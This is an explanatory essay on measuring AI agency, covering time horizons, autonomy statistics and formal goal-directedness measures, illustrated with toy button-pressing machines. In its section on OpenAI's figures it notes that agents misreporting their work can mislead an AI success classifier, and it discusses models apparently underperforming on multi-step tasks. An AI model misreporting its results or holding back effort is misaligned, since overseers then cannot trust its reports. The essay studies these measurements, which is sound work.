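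Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score and recommends using the scores to compare actions with one another, not as precise measurements. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data themselves. They also could not tell whether a trade had actually gone through, and they suspect that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

Claude also classified whether a person was involved in each call. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The researchers checked these classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper bounds. A customer's staff might also review the work later, which the calls would not show.

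### Task-length horizons

The measures so far take little account of how hard the work is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accounts for difficulty with the *50% time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). This is how long human experts take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

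METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how long a person would need to complete a task, not, as the name suggests, how long an agent can act autonomously. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a model with a five-hour horizon may never have run for five hours. Comparing METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 42 minutes of Claude Code's longest turns therefore proves nothing. Anthropic makes this comparison and then warns that the two metrics are not directly comparable.

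METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)ᵇ has to equal 1/4, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

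Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, fits that case. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives its 50% horizon as about sixteen hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as four hours. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about ten minutes. That figure is only an illustration, since METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would need many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on choices of method. Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar is still fair, because few people would let an agent run unsupervised on jobs it fails half the time.

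A model's success rate on individual tasks can be far from 50%, even when the tasks are close in length to its time horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure precisely. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

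In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore increase its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes with a much smaller improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's newest results. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks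 that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent working autonomously for a long time has to judge for itself what is worth doing. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so their designers had already made most of those judgements before the agent started.

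### Research tasks completed unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents independently complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

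These figures reflect both how difficult the tasks were and whether the agent completed them without human help. OpenAI's first report on research acceleration, from September, also gave success rates for tasks in which people had intervened. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention, so counting every success as autonomous would have more than doubled the unaided figure for those tasks.

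The percentages are based on less reliable data than they appear to be. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and agents that misreport what they did can mislead such a classifier. The human completion times were estimates, whereas METR mostly times real people. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement, according to the news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). In a hypothetical example, agents always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If one delegated task in ten is monitoring and the rest are serving-code, the overall rate is 0.1 × 79 + 0.9 × 25, or about 30%. If researchers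 learn to delegate more monitoring, so that it makes up half the tasks, the rate rises to 52% even though the agents haven't improved.

OpenAI also reports how long its agents run. According to Infobae, by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At eight hours to a workday, that is about 46 hours of running time per day, which is possible only because researchers run agents in parallel. The same total could come from a few long runs or many short ones, so it doesn't show how long each agent worked without stopping.

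Naam argues from the OpenAI figures, and similar ones from Google, that charts based on METR's horizon badly overstate what agents can do. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

Some of that gap arises because METR's human times are those of a capable newcomer, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which messier work could well explain. So Naam has a good case against using the horizon to predict how agents will perform inside a company. But calling the measurements themselves "wrong" seems too strong, since METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work.

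### How the rankings reverse

Two invented agents show what happens when all of these are treated as measures of one thing. The *watcher* checks a web server every five minutes and restarts it if it doesn't respond. Its owner started it three weeks ago and hasn't touched it since. The *fixer* finds a fault in a large program, which would take an engineer six hours. It needs 40 minutes of working time but must stop regularly for approval, so it never works for more than 4 minutes at a time.

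| What the proxy tracks | Proxy | Watcher | Fixer | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | User's role | Observer (level 5) | Approver (level 4) | Watcher |
| Endurance | Longest stretch without a stop | 3 weeks | 4 minutes | Watcher |
| Independence of instruction | Score from 1 to 10 | 8 | 4 | Watcher |
| Difficulty | Human time for the task | 1 minute | 6 hours | Fixer |

The monitoring agent ranks first on every measure except task difficulty. It would also rank first on the share of tasks completed without help, unless the evaluator first sorted the tasks by length, as OpenAI does.

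Small changes to the set-up alter the results. If the watcher's owner replaces its continuous loop with a timer that starts a new session for each check, its longest stretch drops from three weeks to a couple of seconds, which is shorter than the fixer's. The fault the fixer has to find is equally hard throughout, but if its user switches off the approval requests, its longest stretch goes from 4 minutes to 40 and its level rises to match the watcher's. Moving the fixer to a model that works 2.5 times as fast then cuts the 40 minutes to 16.

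The watcher doesn't need a language model. A short script with one fixed rule, like the table machine that always pressed the left button, could do its job and would still rank above the fixer on permission. The fixer's six-hour task requires a more capable system, but a success would look the same on METR's curve whether the fixer had predicted what its repair would do or had tried one change after another until the tests passed.

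## Inferring goals and decisions from behaviour

When a system finishes a task, an observer learns what it achieved but not whether it was trying to achieve it. The observer usually has only the system's behaviour to go on. One way to infer a goal from behaviour is to test how well the supposed goal predicts what the system does. Another is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it starts to act differently.

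### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict the path of a ball from its mass and speed. From the *design stance*, we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven because its makers built it to. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as rational. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. This is how we know that a bird will fly off when it sees a cat, even if we know nothing about its nerves or muscles.

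Dennett argues that attributing goals is more than a convenience for people who can't do the physics. In his best argument for this, he imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth, watching a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how the broker's fingers and vocal cords will move. But if they have no idea that he wants to buy shares, they miss the fact that he could have placed the order in countless other ways, all with the same effect on the market. The broker's goal is what those possible movements have in common, and a complete list of his actual movements would not include it.

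On one view, a system has goals and makes decisions when treating it as rational reveals patterns that other descriptions miss. A thermostat fails this condition because we can predict everything it does from its design.

Stephen Stich objected that people often have irrational beliefs and desires, so predictions that assume rationality will often fail. A usable version of Dennett's test therefore has to allow for systems that pursue a goal badly.

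### Scoring a supposed goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure scores how much better a supposed goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. The analyst first writes the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. The next step is to model systems that pursue this goal with every possible degree of success, while assuming as little else about them as possible. For a single decision, these models all have the form

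π(a) = exp(β × E[U|a]) / Σ exp(β × E[U|a′])

where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, E[U|a] is the average utility that follows from it, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β stands for how reliably the system pursues the goal. When β is 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. The score is

score = max over β of E[ln π(a)] − ln(1/n)

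where the average E is over the actions the system really took and n is the number of actions available. The first term measures how well the best-fitting model predicts those actions, and the second measures how well a random guess does. The unit is the *nat*, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms, so 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose that a new machine operates the two-button robot and presses left 90% of the time. The supposed goal is "get batteries", with a utility of 1 for a battery and 0 for anything else. The left button then has an average utility of 0.8 and the right button 0. The best-fitting model also presses left 90% of the time, which takes a β of about 2.75, and the score is

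0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats

The jammed machine always presses left. With β set to infinity, the goal predicts every press with certainty, so the machine scores 0.69, the highest score possible with two actions. A machine that pressed left 80% of the time would score 0.19, and one that pressed at random would score 0.

When a system makes many decisions, the score adds up over all of them. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal in a corner. The best possible policy scored 37.8 when the goal covered one square, but only 16.8 when they enlarged the goal to three squares. More policies do well at an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it.

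### Why the jammed machine wins

The jammed machine scores higher than the 90% machine because the measure rewards consistency, and the jammed machine always presses the same button. The measure also compares each machine with a random choice between two buttons, which is inappropriate for a machine that could only press left. If the analyst had listed "left" as its only possible action, n would be 1 and the score would be 0. But a log of presses doesn't show whether the machine could have pressed right.

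The score also depends on the robot's situation never changing. Suppose the panel swaps the two deliveries on a random half of occasions, and a lamp lights up whenever it does. The jammed machine now presses the battery button half the time, so "get batteries" predicts its presses no better than chance and its score drops to 0. A machine that used the lamp to choose the battery button each time would score 0.69.

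MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness, and warn that it holds only for the situations in which it was measured. They suggest that deliberately changing the system's environment could separate true goals from spurious ones.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to make a profit fits this definition because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They argue that what a system does is not enough to make it an agent, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for stopping the water, but nobody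 thinks it is trying to, and it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

They use the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it sets off to the left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, the two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice should set off away from the square where the cheese probably is. If it does so, it is hard to explain its behaviour without mentioning the cheese.

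A similar experiment distinguishes ends from means. If the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

The same test works on the robot. Suppose an engineer swaps what the buttons deliver, so that the left button now delivers oil (average payoff 3) and the right delivers batteries (average payoff 8).

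| Machine | After the swap | Does it decide, on the causal account? |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed machine | Keeps pressing left | No |
| Table machine | Keeps pressing left | No, unless we count its programmer as part of the system |
| Habit machine | Presses left for a while, then changes to right | Yes, provided that it is still learning |
| Planning machine | Changes to right as soon as it has the new probabilities | Yes, provided that it can get them |

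The habit machine starts with stored values of about 8 for left and 3 for right. Pressing left now yields only 3 on average, so its stored value falls to about 4.7 after ten presses and 3.6 after twenty. Eventually a run of empty deliveries pushes that value below 3, and the machine tries the right button, where it usually gets a battery. After a few more such presses, it settles on the right.

The planning machine can change at once, but only if somebody gives it the new probabilities, because it cannot learn them itself. Otherwise it will press left for ever and fail a test that the simpler habit machine passes. Kenton and colleagues avoid this result by requiring that the system can find out about the change. This requirement seems fair, since a person who failed to notice a secret swap would still have goals.

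Both machines can therefore pass, although only one represents batteries. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the value of a battery, a method psychologists call outcome devaluation.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much we include in it. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its rules are fixed once training ends.

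That conclusion does not apply to every AI system whose training has ended. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but if a user tells it that a certain command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may choose a different command. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues borrow Dennett's distinction between systems that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, since a prompt can teach them things.

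The causal definition also has problems. Kenton and colleagues' method requires the analyst to separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from *mechanisms*, such as the slipperiness that determines how its position depends on its choice. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues object that the method doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. They show that, given two descriptions of the same mouse, the method identifies an agent in only one. The proof that the method identifies all agents and nothing else also assumes that agents always act optimally, which real agents don't.

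I would still put more weight on the swap test than on the predictive score, because a jam can't pass it.

### Whether the decision is up to the system

Some philosophers would say that even the habit machine and the planning machine don't decide, because a decision has to be *up to* the one who makes it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, take this idea from Helen Steward, who described agents in 2012 as "entities that things can be up to". They write that it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover can do astonishing things by itself, but people have prescribed whether and how it explores, so neither is up to the rover.

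The idea excludes things that merely cause change. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, complains that Floridi and Sanders's broadest notion of an agent puts humans in the same class as earthquakes, since both change their surroundings. She finds it harder to classify a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and has a robot carry them out. The laboratory works independently, but its equipment and training fix much of how it does so. Van Lier says this could also be called high-level automation, and she leaves the question open.

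Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil specify that what is up to an agent depends on its surroundings, the range of things it can do, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. These have to influence its goals as well as its actions. A single-celled organism doesn't qualify, because its reaction to light seems to depend on the kind of organism it is and not on anything that has happened to it.

Here, too, the habit machine comes closer to qualifying than the planning machine, because it learned its values. But its builder decided what would count as a reward, and nothing that happens to the machine can change that, so neither clearly qualifies. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 didn't qualify either, though they thought a suitable architecture built around such a model might.

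The swap test does ignore where a system's standards come from. But if inherited wants don't disqualify a cat, wants supplied by a builder shouldn't be enough to disqualify a machine. The relevant factor seems to be how far the system's own history has since reshaped those wants, as in Dung's account of autonomy.

### A table that matches any behaviour

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that would defeat any test based only on behaviour. It converses by looking up its replies in an enormous table, in which its programmers have stored a sensible next reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine would converse as well as a person until it reached that length, but Block argued that all the intelligence on display would be the programmers'.

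Someone could upgrade the table machine in the same way, with a row for every possible history of deliveries. If a row's history showed oil arriving from the left button, the entry would be "right". This machine would pass the swap test and always press the same buttons as the habit machine. Kenton and colleagues' definition can't exclude it, because their definition also concerns what a system does, though over a wider range of situations.

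One reply is that such a table would be too big to exist. Each press can produce a battery, a can of oil or nothing, so a table for 100 presses needs 1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁹⁹ rows, or about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷. That is roughly one row for every 500 atoms in the Earth. The habit machine does the same job with two stored numbers. If a machine of ordinary size handles a long series of varied changes, we can be confident that it isn't using a table.

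Block's point still holds logically, because he only needed the table to be conceivable. No amount of behaviour proves that the right kind of process produced it. But behaviour can be strong evidence, depending on the length and variety of the test. A table for ten presses needs only 29,524 rows, which would fit easily on a phone, so a short test with predictable questions is weak evidence. The same problem arises in practice when an AI model has seen the answers to a benchmark during training.

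As with the original table machine, whoever wrote the table did the comparing, so Kenton and colleagues would say that the table and its programmers together form an agent. *Active Inference* holds that an agent's beliefs and desires must cause its actions, and that an observer must be able to trace this causal link. Block's table would fail that requirement, but we would have to examine the machine's internal workings to find out.

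### Many goals fit the same choices

Even if we open the machine and find that it compares outcomes, its choices may not show which goal it has. If a battery is worth b to the planning machine and a can of oil is worth o, the machine presses left whenever 0.8b is greater than 0.5o. It would press left even if it valued a can of oil at 15 and a battery at 10, because 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. An observer who saw it repeatedly collect batteries would naturally but wrongly conclude that it preferred them to oil.

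To tell the two kinds of machine apart, the experimenter has to change the probabilities. Swapping the buttons doesn't help, because both kinds would follow the batteries to the right. If both buttons delivered half the time, the machine that prefers oil would choose oil. The experimenter could also measure the preference by lowering the probability of a battery step by step. A machine that values a battery at 10 and oil at 6 changes to oil when that probability falls below 0.3, and one that values them at 10 and 15 changes when it falls below 0.75.

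The predictive score has a worse version of this problem. The 90% machine scores 0.37 for both "get batteries" and "avoid oil". It also scores 0.37 for "get oil", because the measure gives reliable avoidance of an outcome the same score as reliable pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would fix the "get oil" score. All four original machines also get the maximum score for "press left", as any fixed policy does when the supposed goal concerns its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

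The score also doesn't show whether the robot wants batteries for their own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a later result only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier result as for the later one. If the robot wants batteries only so that it can run a motor tomorrow, it will still score at least as high for getting batteries as for running the motor. Kenton and colleagues' experiments can distinguish wanting batteries for their own sake from wanting them for the motor, but only if the analyst has included the motor in the model. Otherwise, their method labels the battery as the goal.

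Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish between how a goal is written and what it means. If we double each item's worth to the robot and add 5, a battery is worth 25, a can of oil 17 and nothing 5, but the robot makes the same choices. Abel and Ho would say that the two sets of numbers mean the same thing because they represent the same preferences.

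They also describe goals that can't be written as a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a light on the panel can be red or green, and the robot's owner wants it to press the same button under both colours but doesn't mind which button. For "always left" to beat "left on red, right on green", pressing left on green must earn more than pressing right. For "always right" to beat "right on red, left on green", pressing right on green must earn more than pressing left. No reward of this kind can satisfy both conditions, so an analyst who considers only such rewards will never find the owner's goal, however long the log is.

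This limits what we can predict. Suppose that the right button starts to deliver oil every time. The machine with worths of 10 and 6 compares 8 with 6 and stays on the left, while the machine with worths of 10 and 15 compares 8 with 15 and moves to the right, even though their logs were identical until then. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives general bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment, given only its behaviour in earlier ones and the assumption that a world model guides it. The bounds are a theoretical limit, so a cleverer analysis of the same data won't narrow them.

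Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour alone supports only limited predictions about what a system will do in new situations, even when the system does choose by predicting outcomes. This matters for Dennett's argument because the main attraction of the intentional stance was that it works in situations nobody has seen before.

### Low ability and weak goals

A system that isn't very good at what it is trying to do may also look less goal-directed than it is. Suppose two robots each press the left-hand button 90% of the time. The first has a steady arm and chooses the right-hand button one time in ten. The second always aims for the left-hand button, but its arm slips one time in ten. Both robots have a predictive score of 0.37.

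Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a system with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Both robots earn 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 per press, and pressing at random would earn 5.5. With a steady arm, the first robot could have earned 8, so it scores (7.5 − 5.5) / (8 − 5.5) = 0.8. The second could not have earned more than 7.5, so it scores 1.

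To apply this to language models, Everitt and colleagues had to measure ability separately. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors on that test to simulate how tall its towers would have been if it had measured the blocks as carefully in the tower task as it did in the test.

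Most of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier, scored below 1. They could measure a block well when that was their only task, but often took too few measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little.

Combining several steps may be an ability in its own right, which a test of each step separately wouldn't measure. The models that Everitt and colleagues describe in a caption as slacking off may therefore lack this ability, rather than be making less effort. Similarly, a cook who can make a sauce and roast a chicken may still burn one while attending to the other, even when trying hard at both. The researchers did find that the score differs from the general decline in performance over long texts, which rules out that decline as the explanation, but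 not a difficulty with combining steps.

The correction doesn't deal with the jammed machine, either. The machine can only press left, so it gets the 8 that pressing left allows and scores a perfect 1. Everitt and colleagues also considered judging a language model's persistence by how many measurements it takes, but point out that a model can get stuck in a loop and repeat the same output. The count would then be high because the model was stuck, just as the jammed machine never misses a battery because it can only press left.

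### Whether goals can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Several of their objections are problem cases for MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that doesn't. If the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is again equally good.

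The measure works better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest when no action makes a difference to the supposed goal. In a maze without cheese, for example, every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally directed towards the cheese. But a score of 0 means only that the behaviour is no evidence of the goal, which is the correct conclusion when there is no cheese.

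Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not still go for the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat it. An experimenter can test any one of these possibilities, as with the batteries and the oil, but the goal can always be divided more finely. In practice, people stop when the remaining possibilities no longer matter to them. Someone who wants to keep mice out of a kitchen, for example, doesn't need to know which cheese they prefer.

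Goals are also harder to infer when several agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and an outside observer has the same problem. Existing methods for such cases quickly become too slow to compute as the number of possible decisions grows. This counts against using the measures on groups of AI agents, though it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

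Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals aren't directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same thing. The result is weak evidence about agents, since sorting data points into two groups isn't much like pursuing a goal, and a classifier that fails on raw weights might succeed on a network's activity. They also cite a more interesting study of mice, which found brain cells that track how far the animal has got through a task. This suggests that an animal can reach a goal without storing a description of it.

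They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. Kenton and colleagues would accept much of this, because they say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model. But a measurement that depends on a choice can still be objective once someone has made that choice. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, yet everyone who measures from the platform should get the same answer. Similarly, anyone who lists two buttons and the goal "get batteries" will give the jammed machine a score of 0.69, and anyone who swaps the deliveries will see the machine keep pressing left.

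## What understanding an outcome requires

If a robot passes the swap test, there is some reason to attribute a goal to it, but it may still not understand what pressing a button does. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and therefore about what else the robot would need.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of observations. The other calculates it from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, the table program gets 83% of the answers right and the formula program only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. If understanding means doing well on that test, the table program understands falling objects better. If it depends on what is inside the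 program, the formula program has the stronger claim to understanding, because it represents how distance depends on time.

The formula would also do better on a different test. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, it doesn't give a distance for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 30.6 metres. So the formula can still rank higher under an account based on performance, as long as that account includes performance on new questions.

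### Abilities, explanations and skills

*Collective Understanding* (Delarivière, 2020) argues that understanding something means having enough of the abilities appropriate to it. One ability isn't enough, because a student can memorise the answer to an exam question without knowing what it means. That student will probably fail to put the answer in different words, apply it to a practical problem or say what would have happened if things had been different. Which abilities count depends on what the people attributing understanding care about.

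He gives two arguments against defining understanding by mental states. The first is that nobody can observe another person's mental states, so under that definition nobody could know whether Euclid understood geometry. The second is that we can tell which mental states count as understanding only by what they enable a person to do. If a brilliant geometer turned out to have unusual mental states, we would conclude that there is more than one way to understand geometry. The first argument is weaker for machines, because researchers can inspect a program's internals. The second still applies, because researchers who find an interesting pattern inside a neural network have to check what the network does with it before calling it understanding.

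*Understanding not know-how* (2018) accepts that understanding involves abilities, but argues that these are the cognitive abilities found in ordinary factual knowledge, not practical ones. By that standard, a robot's success at getting batteries would show only a practical ability. To show understanding, the robot would have to draw the right conclusions about the buttons.

Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that an explanation succeeds if and only if it answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Prediction alone doesn't answer these questions. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm, but turning the dial wouldn't cause one, because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Woodward therefore asks what would happen under an *intervention*, which is a change to the supposed cause that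 can affect the result only through that cause.

A robot can mistake a sign of an outcome for a way to produce it, like someone who tries to change the weather by moving a barometer's needle. Suppose a green light on a panel comes on whenever the left button has a battery ready to dispense. A system trained on recordings of the panel could use the light to predict very well when a battery is ready. But if the system switched on the light to get a battery, none would come out.

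Explanations can also be deeper or shallower, depending on how many questions we can use them to answer about what would have happened otherwise. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) discusses a formula that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it receives. If each extra litre of water adds 2 centimetres, we can work out that three more litres would have added 6. But the formula fails if somebody pours on a whole season's water on the last day. Galileo's law of falling objects is also limited, because it holds near the Earth's surface but not on Mars. Newton's laws are deeper because they include the planet's mass and radius, so they apply on both planets.

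*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) starts from Michael Hannon's distinction between three kinds of understanding. *Explanatory understanding* is grasping a correct explanation, *objectual understanding* is grasping enough of the connections within a subject, and *pragmatic understanding* is being able to do something. The two-button robot would have explanatory understanding if it grasped why the left button delivers a battery, objectual understanding if it grasped how buttons, batteries and motors fit together, and pragmatic understanding if it could get a battery.

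Stuart thinks that ability alone is not enough even for pragmatic understanding. Someone with perfect eyesight sees more detail than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but doesn't understand more. A radiologist who can find a tumour in an X-ray understands something, because she worked to learn the skill and controls how she uses it. Stuart requires that the agent be responsible for having its skills, and concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding. But this requirement is partly about whether the agent deserves credit. A robot built with all its information would deserve no praise for having it, but would foresee the same outcomes as a robot that had learned the same information.

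### Five conditions

Together, these accounts suggest five conditions for saying that a system understands the outcome of its action:

- *Prediction*: it has information about what the action will lead to.
- *Alternatives*: it has the same kind of information about actions it doesn't take.
- *Mechanism*: it has information about why the action has that effect, so it can work out when the effect would change or fail.
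- *Stakes*: it registers what the outcome matters for, and to whom.
- *Use*: all this information guides its choice.

A driver who brakes at a red light usually meets all five conditions. She expects the car to stop if she brakes and to roll into the junction if she doesn't. She knows that ice would make the car slide and that people are crossing, and she brakes because of all this.

Woodward's account requires alternatives and mechanism, because both consist of answers to what-if questions. It doesn't require use, since a physics textbook can contain those answers without using them. Explanatory understanding requires mechanism. Objectual understanding seems to require stakes as well, because a battery's purpose is one of its connections to other things. Pragmatic understanding depends mostly on use, and Stuart allows that people can master a method before anyone can explain it. Delarivière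 doesn't treat any single condition as necessary. Still, someone deciding whether to let an agent delete files, or whom to blame when it deletes the wrong ones, has good reason to ask for all five.

The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but a system can meet a later condition without meeting an earlier one. A child can know that flicking a switch will wake the baby without knowing anything about wiring.

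Using information is a separate condition because a system can contain information that it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues imagine finding that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, even though the person often misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

In *The problem of scene understanding by artificial autonomous agents*, Bielecka and Bielecki (2025) put something like stakes at the centre of understanding in robots. They describe six levels of processing, which start with cleaning up a camera image and go on to recognising objects and the relations between them. At the highest level, understanding, the robot attaches meanings to what it has recognised. For example, a strawberry-picking robot has to tell a person standing in its way from a person's shadow, which it can safely drive over, and a fixed obstacle from a bucket that it could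 move. Bielecka and Bielecki also say that the robot must compare the state it predicted with the state it achieved, which is how it would find out that a prediction was wrong.

### The four machines

| Machine | Prediction | Alternatives | Mechanism | Stakes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed machine | No | No | No | No | No |
| Table machine | No | No | No | No | No |
| Habit machine | Payoff only | Payoff only | No | No | Yes, for the payoff |
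| Planning machine | Yes | Yes | No | One number per item | Yes |

How many of the conditions the habit machine meets depends on which outcome it is said to understand. It meets three if the outcome is the payoff, but none if the outcome is a battery, because it stores nothing about batteries.

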